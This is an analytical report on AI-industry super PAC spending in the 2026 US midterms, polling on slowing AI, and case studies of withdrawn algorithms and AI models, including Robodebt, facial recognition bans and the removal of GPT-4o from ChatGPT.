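In the 2026 American midterm elections, AI companies and their investors spent heavily on candidates for the first time. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. The amounts below come from different counts, some based on filings and some on the groups' own claims.

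| Network | Main backers | What it wanted | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | $80.8 million in filings; more than $140 million by its own account | $37.3 million for or against candidates; at least $54 million in all |
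| Meta's committees | Meta | State politicians who would go easy on the industry | At least $65 million, held by two committees | $1.9 million by June |
| Public First | Anthropic, people who work there, and undisclosed donors | Stronger safeguards | At least $50 million, through an affiliated non-profit | More than $63 million, by its own account |

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, has claimed to have raised much more than its filings show. NOTUS reported its claim of $125 million for late 2025, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it had raised a little over $50 million by the end of that year. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the claim for the whole group had risen past $140 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on federal filings, shows $75.5 million by 31 March, including $75 million from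 Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. The $140 million figure may include promises and money for an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

Four people therefore supplied almost all of the disclosed money, which makes this a highly concentrated interest. Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to the affiliated non-profit, on condition that it did not use the money for elections. The condition may make little practical difference if the non-profit could then spend other donors' money on candidates.

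Meta spent far less than it set aside. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracking site, Meta had four committees. Two paid for campaigns in Texas and Illinois, while the two largest, holding $45 million and $20 million, had done nothing by June. A company can still gain from money it doesn't spend, because a legislator who knows about a $20 million fund in her state may hesitate to annoy its owner, though this effect can't be seen in filings.

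Public First, which supported regulation, spent about $9 million more than Leading the Future, which opposed it, according to the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Olson's theory would not predict this if the only supporters were scattered citizens with little at stake. Oliver and Marwell's idea of a critical mass fits better, since a few wealthy people who cared intensely paid for a benefit that everyone would share. It also helped that one of the largest AI companies wanted rules that its competitors opposed.

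### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over a congressional seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates in 2026 was Alex Bores, a state assembly member with a graduate degree in computer science. He was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers that the governor signed in December 2025. The district was so safely Democratic that the party's primary would decide the winner.

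According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, Bores proposed independent safety tests for frontier models in addition to disclosure, along with contingency plans that included a possible kill switch if development turned catastrophic. This brought him closer to supporting withdrawal than most candidates who made AI an issue.

Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and spent more than $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked him for his past job at the data company Palantir and for taking money from other AI groups. Groups that favour regulation then spent more than $19 million to support him. Over $13 million of this came from Public First's Democratic arm, $3.3 million from a committee funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from another committee with ties to AI workers and the AI safety movement.

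Bores lost the 23 June primary to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* gives Lasher about 39.1% of the vote and Bores 34%, with several other candidates far behind.

Leading the Future could claim a win, but the race is weak evidence that its money made a difference. Lasher had been the favourite from the start. He had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future spent about $18 million on Lasher's side, against $19 million on Bores's. Because both sides spent so much, and nearly the same amount, it is hard to judge what effect either side's money had.

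Bores also gained ground while Leading the Future was attacking him. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% in November to 31% on the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an April poll, and the gap was four points or less in the May polls. The attacks may have helped him by turning a local primary into national news, but the advertising on his behalf may also have helped, and Transformer could not separate the two effects.

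Lasher, the winner, also campaigned on AI safety and supported a national moratorium on building data centres. He said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies involved, so a voter who cared about regulating AI could reasonably have picked either man.

The attack on Bores followed a precedent in the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and warn other politicians. Leading the Future may have hoped for the same effect, but the attack led to a loss of donor support. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the primary that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The group's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, later distanced himself from it. The attack may still have deterred other politicians, but there would be no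 record of those who quietly decided never to sponsor an AI bill.

### Why the spending fell

In July observers expected the networks to spend more as November approached. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still had $31 million available and that the biggest spending might lie ahead.

Instead, spending fell after the primaries. Sledge found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, $21.3 million of it into the fight over Bores. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's own figures show a similar fall. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, it spent $27.38 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election. It finished with just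 over $20 million unspent.

The campaign-finance and industry observers whom Sledge interviewed think the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said instead that money has more effect in a primary, when voters barely know the candidates and the candidates' views on AI policy are still forming. This explanation has some merit, because many seats are safe for one party and are decided in the primary. But it does not easily explain why the group still held so much money in July.

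The behaviour of Leading the Future's network in October suggests that unpopularity played a part. The network set up a new committee, Building the Future, which began running advertisements only in the middle of the month. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks the industry's political money, describes the committee as the network's arm for promoting data centres. By the end of September the committee had reported raising nothing, according to Transformer, so voters had little chance to learn who was paying. It spent all of its $2.51 million on one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina.

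### What happened on 3 November

Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. The AI super PAC network spent a total of $4.8 million on her, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Leading the Future's overall record looks much better than Public First's. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won (85%), compared with ten of 17 for Public First (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of that count.

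Those percentages mostly reflect whom each network chose to support. Leading the Future spent its general-election money mainly on safe seats, where its candidates would have won without it. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much this can inflate a success rate. Fairshake boasted that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only ten of 18 competitive races.

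Results in closer and better-known races give a fairer picture.

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Montana, House | Leading the Future's network, $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican); Guardrails Alliance spent against him | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future's network, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Lost |
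| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future's network, over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) in the primaries | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law |
| California, House | Public First, $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener (Democrat), who wrote California's AI law | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Lost |
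| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Won |

Party explains most of the results in this table better than AI does. Every losing candidate whom a network supported was a Republican, and it was a terrible year for Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also furious about the cost of living and the war in Iran. If voters had been punishing candidates for taking money from opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. But in the closest races, most Republicans from both camps lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

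One result does not fit the party explanation. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, campaigned against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting congressman from Los Angeles, and spent $300,000 to support his challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Gomez lost. Both candidates were Democrats, so the race is more informative than the others, but it is a single race, and candidates lose for many reasons.

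Early commentary made the AI industry's election results look worse than AI spending alone would justify. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White calculated that crypto and AI groups had together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the cryptocurrency industry spent about $64 million of the losing money trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Without that Ohio race, the losing total falls to about $11 million.

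An industry that backs candidates who are likely to win gains access to them but little else, and some of the winners disagree with their funders. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among Leading the Future's biggest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails for AI. The network also spent over $2 million promoting Byron Donalds in Florida's race for governor, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

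A hearing can still be valuable to a group that only has to stop bills. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", according to NDTV Profit. An industry could lose most of the close races and still have enough allies to block a law.

### What voters say about slowing AI

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI restrained. The table lists four surveys from 2023 and 2025 and two results from 2026. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that has often worked on AI risk. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute campaign for stronger controls, so their questions deserve more scrutiny. Gallup ran its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to lead in AI.

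| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | Support or oppose a pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | Slow down or speed up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
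| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Gallup, as Campaign Legal Center reports it | US adults, 2026 | Support or oppose AI data centres in their local area | 70% oppose |
| NBC exit poll | US voters, November 2026 | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds say more harm |

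These questions measure different things. The 80% in Gallup's 2025 survey chose safety rules even if they slowed progress, which is much weaker than wanting a halt. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey includes both people who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe and people who would never allow it. A government could satisfy most of the Gallup group by promising to keep testing, without stopping anything.

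Wording also changes the answers. In the spring of 2023, after an open letter from AI researchers and executives called for a six-month pause, YouGov found 58% to 61% support, depending on how it phrased the question. Rethink Priorities, polling in the same month as YouGov, found 51%. Support outweighed opposition in both polls, but the gap between them is a reason not to base an argument on any single percentage.

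The polls provide little evidence about public support for withdrawing AI that people already use. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) explains that people objected to local data centres mainly because of the environment and their quality of life, which is not the same as objecting to AI. None of the other questions in the table involves giving something up. If pollsters told people that a halt would mean a worse assistant at work or a slower search for medicines, support for it would probably fall, though these surveys can't show by how much.

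### Broad support and low priority

Most people who support a halt care more about other things. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Throughout 2025, about 1% or fewer named advancing technology. AI has surely become more prominent since then, after a year of arguments about data centres, jobs and cyberattacks. But Transformer concluded from the Bores race that AI was not yet a winning issue among Democratic voters, and in November the cost of living and the war mattered more to voters.

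In a poll, a diffuse interest appears as broad support with low priority. Respondents spend a few seconds considering AI alone, so their answers show how many people are on each side. In an election, each voter chooses one candidate for every issue at once, so the effect of AI on the result depends on how many people would change their vote over it.

Suppose that 70% of voters want a halt to frontier development and 30% do not, and that 2% of the supporters would switch parties over it, compared with 10% of the opponents, who include people with jobs and savings at stake. A politician who backed the halt would gain 1.4% of the electorate and lose 3%, so she would do better to oppose it even though most voters want it.

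If the share of supporters who would switch rose from 2% to 5% in this example, she would gain 3.5% and still lose 3%, so backing the halt would gain her more votes than it lost. Campaigners who cannot raise support above 70% could therefore still win by making a few more supporters care enough to switch. An accident could have the same effect, as Fukushima did in Germany. Most users of AI tools may not be intense opponents, since half of them would give up such tools for a month for about $11.

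Residents near a proposed data centre expect noise, higher electricity bills and pressure on water supplies. Because these losses are concentrated, residents have a reason to organise. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them, probably because the two sources define a measure differently.

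A ballot measure also lets a voter oppose a data centre without voting against her preferred party. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates for statewide office in Texas and Ohio who used voters' unease about data centres to help defeat Republicans. This is evidence that the issue can influence an ordinary election when it is tied to household bills. It is weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe can do the same, because that fear isn't tied to a particular place or a household expense.

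### New rules and existing systems

Almost none of this money and voting concerned the removal of AI that people already use. NDTV Profit calls both Leading the Future and Public First "unabashed promoters of AI". The data centre votes came closest to withdrawal, but they stopped new buildings and did not take chatbots away from voters.

In the dispute over state AI laws, the status quo favoured the industry's opponents. New York, Colorado and California had already passed rules, and the industry needed Congress to override them. Congress refused twice in 2025 because members of both parties objected, according to NOTUS. Baumgartner and colleagues would predict roughly this result for a well-funded group trying to change existing policy, and it does not show that the industry would be weak when defending it.

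In a fight over withdrawing an AI system, the industry would be defending the status quo. It could win by persuading 41 senators, or a single committee chair, to do nothing. Supporters of withdrawal would need to pass a new law while many of them cared more about other issues.

Campaigners for withdrawal would probably have less money than the supporters of regulation had in 2026. Anthropic helped fund Public First because it wanted stronger rules for an industry in which it meant to keep competing. It is much less likely to fund a campaign to withdraw its own products, and it might join its rivals in opposing one.

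Local withdrawals face fewer of these obstacles. A city council can cancel a contract by a simple majority, and residents who know the software has harmed them have a stronger motive to turn up than voters worried about a distant risk. The 60-vote rule and the super PACs matter most for a national ban or a halt to frontier development, where the benefits are also the most diffuse.

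## Algorithms that governments and companies cancelled

City councils, welfare agencies and companies drop AI systems fairly often, and researchers have compiled three lists of cases. Most entries are automated decision systems, software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. The lists are the best available record of how an organisation comes to give up a system, but they include only cases that somebody noticed.

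### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked academics and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 systems, wrote case studies of 12, and interviewed 23 people.

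Public bodies had put 31 of the 61 systems into use before cancelling them, and dropped nine after a trial and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues classed these as pre-emptive, although some of the police forces covered may have quietly tried the technology. So only about half of the cases involved an agency giving up a system that was part of its work.

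Redden and colleagues recorded every cause that seemed to have contributed to a cancellation, which comes to about 2.4 causes per system.

| Cause | Number of systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
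| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Agencies most often cancelled a system because they doubted that it worked. These cases are a weak test of the claim that concentrated losses block withdrawal, because an agency loses little by dropping a tool that does not work. Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems cancelled at that stage, 17 had attracted critical press coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

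The 19 cases of legal action include nine city councils that passed bans. Redden and colleagues also counted ten court challenges, of which eight succeeded, one was still undecided, and one became unnecessary because the agency dropped the system first. These figures don't show how often lawsuits succeed, because a list of cancelled systems leaves out every system that survived a lawsuit.

Suppliers with a lot to lose can make withdrawal expensive. Indiana automated its welfare applications under a contract with IBM, and thousands of people wrongly lost food stamps, health cover and other benefits. The contract still bound the state after the failure became clear, and the state and IBM fought a long court case over it.

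In Boston, the organised losers were members of the public. School officials there used an algorithm to plan bus routes that would make pick-up times fairer across the city, an effort the American Civil Liberties Union called admirable. They had not consulted parents, and they dropped the plan after many parents protested that the new timetable would disrupt their lives. Parents facing upheaval within months had a stronger reason to protest than other families had to defend a somewhat fairer timetable. The imbalance that protects AI systems already in use can therefore also stop new ones from being adopted.

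### Forty campaigns and why some succeeded

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studies campaigns against algorithms rather than cancellations, so it includes campaigns that failed. The researchers chose 40 campaigns, 16 of them outside the United States, after searching three databases of AI incidents, reading earlier research, and consulting a group that campaigns against surveillance. By the time of writing, owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still running.

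The 60% figure is not the success rate of campaigns in general, because Johnson and colleagues picked cases with plenty of public documents and stopped adding more when new ones taught them nothing further. They also counted a system as abandoned if a single place had dropped it. Their successes therefore include PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen, although only some of the dozens of American police departments that had used it had stopped.

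They divided the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

- **Discovery.** People learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
- **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal-aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate how a proposed formula would affect 1,200 patients.
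- **Dissemination.** Critics take their evidence to the press, social media or the street.
- **Dialogue.** The owner responds, often by denying the harm and sometimes by retracting the denial later.
- **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, abandons it or changes nothing, unless a court or legislature decides first.
- **Death.** The owner switches the system off and deals, or fails to deal, with the people it harmed.

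Johnson and colleagues compared systems that were cancelled within days with others that lasted for years, and found seven factors that helped explain the difference.

| Factor | What they observed |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Consumer products fell faster than systems that agencies used on people who might not know about them |
| Purpose | Critics could campaign against a purpose that the owner had stated openly, such as cutting spending on care |
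| Dependence | Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than software on which other procedures relied |
| Public notice | Some owners who announced a system early dropped it before it did harm, while others ran theirs unnoticed for months or years |
| Access | Independent tests were very effective, but outsiders often could not get at the system to run them |
| Visible criticism | Press coverage and viral posts brought faster responses |
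| Law and regulation | Legislatures could pass a new ban far faster than courts could apply existing law |

Most of these factors concern what people know. Olson's argument concerns people who know what they have at stake, but many people in these cases did not know that an algorithm had judged them. Publicity can change that quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years trying out a tool to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical investigation. A senator then asked about racial bias, and the department decided to stop using the tool two weeks after the story appeared. Families could hardly have organised in that time, but officials now had to defend the tool in public.

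Court cases took years and a lot of work. After an algorithm cut people's home care in Idaho, their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours on the case, which hardly any of the clients could have afforded. In Arkansas, a similar algorithm ran for three years before the state abandoned it. The state paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs but did not compensate hundreds of others who had also lost care. The supplier, interRAI, paid none of the settlement.

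A supplier that loses one customer can usually find others. After Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. A supplier therefore has much less reason to fight a local cancellation than a national ban, which would close its whole market. This may be one reason local withdrawals are common, and it makes a city's success weak evidence that a national government could do the same.

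### The projects that nobody hears about

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, began with a public database of AI incidents with 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the column that describes how the owner responded for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", which produced 143 entries. They then removed cases that did not involve AI and cases where the owner had only changed the system or later brought it back, which left 91 abandonments. Owners had deployed 85% of these systems before abandoning them.

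They also surveyed people who build or manage AI. Twenty-eight respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought the organisation should have abandoned but did not. Many of the 12 ended before deployment. The table compares the causes in the two sources.

| Cause | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or pressure from users, staff, critics and others | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
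| Law and regulation | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Technical problems in development | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Shortage of money, expertise or computing power | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

Chappidi and Singh give slightly different counts for some of these causes in their text, but the pattern is the same. The reasons were mostly ethical and legal in the cases that reached the press, while most of the projects that practitioners reported were too difficult, too expensive or no longer wanted.

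The survey is too small to support precise percentages, its respondents volunteered through professional networks, and five of the 17 cases were not abandonments. It still suggests that withdrawal usually involves less conflict than the published lists imply. The reasons owners give in public may also be incomplete. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of producing misinformation, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it online.

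Like the histories of famous bans, the lists leave out harmful systems that nobody contested. Dividing 91 by 2,109 therefore doesn't show that owners withdraw about 4% of harmful systems. The database also includes incidents that involved no AI system that anyone could withdraw, and it records a withdrawal only if someone reported it.

Public registers could help with this problem. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York publish lists of the algorithms they use, so a researcher could follow every system on a register, whether or not anyone had criticised it. She could compare systems that have powerful defenders with those that don't, which none of the three collections allows.

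### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how slowly a government may withdraw a harmful system even when the people it harms know they are affected. Between 2015 and 2019 the government accused hundreds of thousands of people of being overpaid welfare. Its software averaged each person's yearly income from tax records over the fortnights of the year and compared that average with the income the person had reported each fortnight. The method was simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, but it gave wrong results for many people whose income varied.

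Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year, treat that as income she had hidden while on benefits, and calculate a debt. As Redden and colleagues stress, she would then have to prove she did not owe the money.

The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in this way, or roughly A$4,000 per person. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) describes how the welfare agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of a Melbourne mother, Felicity de Somerville, in 2017. Some people lost their homes or went without food, and a later public inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. The gains from withdrawing the scheme were therefore highly concentrated, as they were with Michigan's MiDAS.

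The victims nevertheless had trouble acting together. Many were poor or ill, and each saw only her own letter, which said she was at fault. Volunteers started a campaign called Not My Debt that collected people's stories and helped them see their cases were not unusual. A debt of A$4,000 is a lot to someone on benefits but far less than the cost of a federal court case, so suing alone made no sense for most of them.

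Publicly funded lawyers got around this. Victoria Legal Aid supported Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, who took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government cancelled Masterton's debt after she sued, which left the court with little to decide. But the government had seized Amato's tax refund, so she still had a claim for interest on the money. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and days later it conceded in court that Amato's debt had no legal basis.

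One case over a debt of less than A$3,000 therefore helped hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had contributed nothing to it. In Olson's terms they were free riders, but the case went ahead because one organisation had the money and the motive to bring it. Amato did not need an electoral majority either, as the government that ran Robodebt had won a national election only six months before it gave up the scheme.

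The government, not a software company, fought to keep Robodebt. It had counted on the money in its budget and would be embarrassed if the scheme proved unlawful. Government lawyers had warned against the method before the scheme began. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that a senior official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing a Cabinet submission. It also found that in 2017 another senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government.

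*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists government lawyers, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that did not or could not stop the scheme. Tribunal members ruled against individual debts from 2017, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government did not appeal, so no higher court considered whether the debts were lawful for two years.

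Compensation took much longer than withdrawal. Victims began a class action in 2019, and the government settled it in 2020. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*, the government agreed to pay back more than A$720 million and to pay 400,000 people A$112 million in compensation, about A$280 each.

A new government took office in 2022 and set up the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in PM Transcripts' *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Evidence it uncovered allowed the victims to reopen their case. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action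 settlement approved* (2026). The payments average A$3,800 each and brought the scheme's total cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion.

*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company financing the Robodebt class action was still in court in August 2026. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official for prosecution because some of their admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial, according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026).

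Withdrawing Robodebt took nearly four years, and paying its victims took another six and a half. The case is encouraging for people who want to remove a system that breaks the law and harms identifiable people, since one claimant can be enough to get it withdrawn. It is much less encouraging for supporters of a halt to frontier AI development, who would find it even harder than the asbestos campaigners did to show an injury and might have no broken law to point to.

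### Facial recognition bans and their reversal

Legislatures can withdraw a technology without waiting for a lawsuit, but they can also bring it back. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities with such bans, which followed years of campaigning. The campaigners relied heavily on an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

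The benefits of a ban, fewer false matches, were spread across many people, while the losses fell on police departments, which are permanent, well organised and influential with politicians. Johnson and colleagues note that police unions and conservative groups paid for lobbying against the bans.

Violent crime rose across much of the United States from 2020, and several governments changed their minds.

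| Place | The ban | What changed | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | October 2020, on nearly all police use | 2021: exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation | Law-enforcement agencies |
| New Orleans | December 2020, on police use | July 2022: police may use it to investigate violent crimes | The mayor and the police chief |
| Virginia | July 2021, on local police use without the legislature's approval | July 2022: police may use it under conditions | Police organisations |
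| California | January 2020, for three years, on use with police body cameras | January 2023: the ban expired | Police groups, which opposed renewal |

New Orleans is the clearest reversal. The council passed its ban in 2020, the year of the protests over George Floyd's murder, when distrust of the police was unusually high. By 2022 killings had risen sharply, and the mayor and the police chief argued that officers needed every available tool. Voters could identify murder victims and their families, but not the people a false match might harm in future. To voters, at least, the concentrated interests therefore now favored the technology.

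Opponents of regulation in California had less to do because the ban had an end date. A bill to extend it failed in 2022, and the ban then expired without a repeal vote. The status quo experiments would predict this weakness in temporary bans.

Most American cities that banned police facial recognition, however, had not repealed their bans by 2025. Where legislators did relent, they still restricted how police could use the technology. Virginia's 2022 law requires software that scores at least 98% in federal accuracy tests, and it forbids officers to use the software to track people in public in real time or to arrest someone based on a match alone.

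Police can also get around a ban that remains law. *The Washington Post* found in May 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had both banned police use of facial recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A year later the newspaper reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, although the 2022 rules allowed only searches in specific violent crime cases. Counting bans therefore overstates how much police have stopped using the technology.

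### The exceptions in the European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places. This technology scans people's faces or other physical features as they pass and compares them with a database. The ban took effect in February 2025, with exceptions that national governments had fought to include.

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already allowed exceptions for serious crime. Civil liberties groups campaigned for a complete ban, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for one. National governments, which run the police, wanted wider powers. The two sides reached a compromise in December 2023 that lets police use live identification when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

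- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and stop if they do not get it. The Act still allows police to search recorded footage afterwards under separate rules, which is the kind of search that New Orleans allowed in 2022.

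The Parliament got the general rule it wanted, but the governments got exceptions for the cases their police cared about most. A diffuse interest in privacy can evidently be enough to pass a ban, but an organised group that loses the main argument can still bargain over the details, which fewer people follow.

The Act gives opponents of the technology one advantage that California's law did not. Police can use the exceptions only in countries that have passed a law allowing them, so the ban stays complete in the others. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

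## Withdrawals of general-purpose models

Most algorithms that governments have cancelled did one job for one agency. A general-purpose model does many jobs for millions of people, so withdrawing one should provoke wider resistance. Between August 2025 and September 2026, companies and the US government withdrew, paused or shelved several such models.

| What stopped | Who decided | Who lost | Who objected | How long | Outcome |
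|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | OpenAI | Users who preferred it | Users on X and Reddit | 7 to 12 August 2025 | Restored to paying users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second removal | OpenAI | Users who still chose it | The same campaign, now larger | Since 13 February 2026 | Not reversed |
| Claude in US agencies | The President and the Pentagon | Anthropic, and offices and contractors that used Claude | Anthropic, in two lawsuits | Since 27 February 2026 | Courts split; removal continues at the Pentagon |
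| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government | Anthropic and its customers | Anthropic and over 100 security specialists | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Reversed, with new safeguards |
| Some training of new models | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | The companies themselves | No outside users to object | A few weeks in summer 2026; OpenAI again from September | Summer pauses over; OpenAI set no end date for the later one |
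| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI, and customers waiting for it | No outside users to object | Since September 2026 | Unreleased |

### Why GPT-4o came back once

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, the company made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users.

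Users began protesting within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that subscribers were cancelling and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, got mostly complaints when he took questions about GPT-5 on Reddit. On 10 August, Altman said GPT-4o would return. It was back for all paying users by 12 August, the date SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) gives for his announcement. VentureBeat reported that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

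*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% described an attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described relying on it for work; some described both. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that he was not Rui without GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found similar grief among Japanese users, one of whom had cried all morning.

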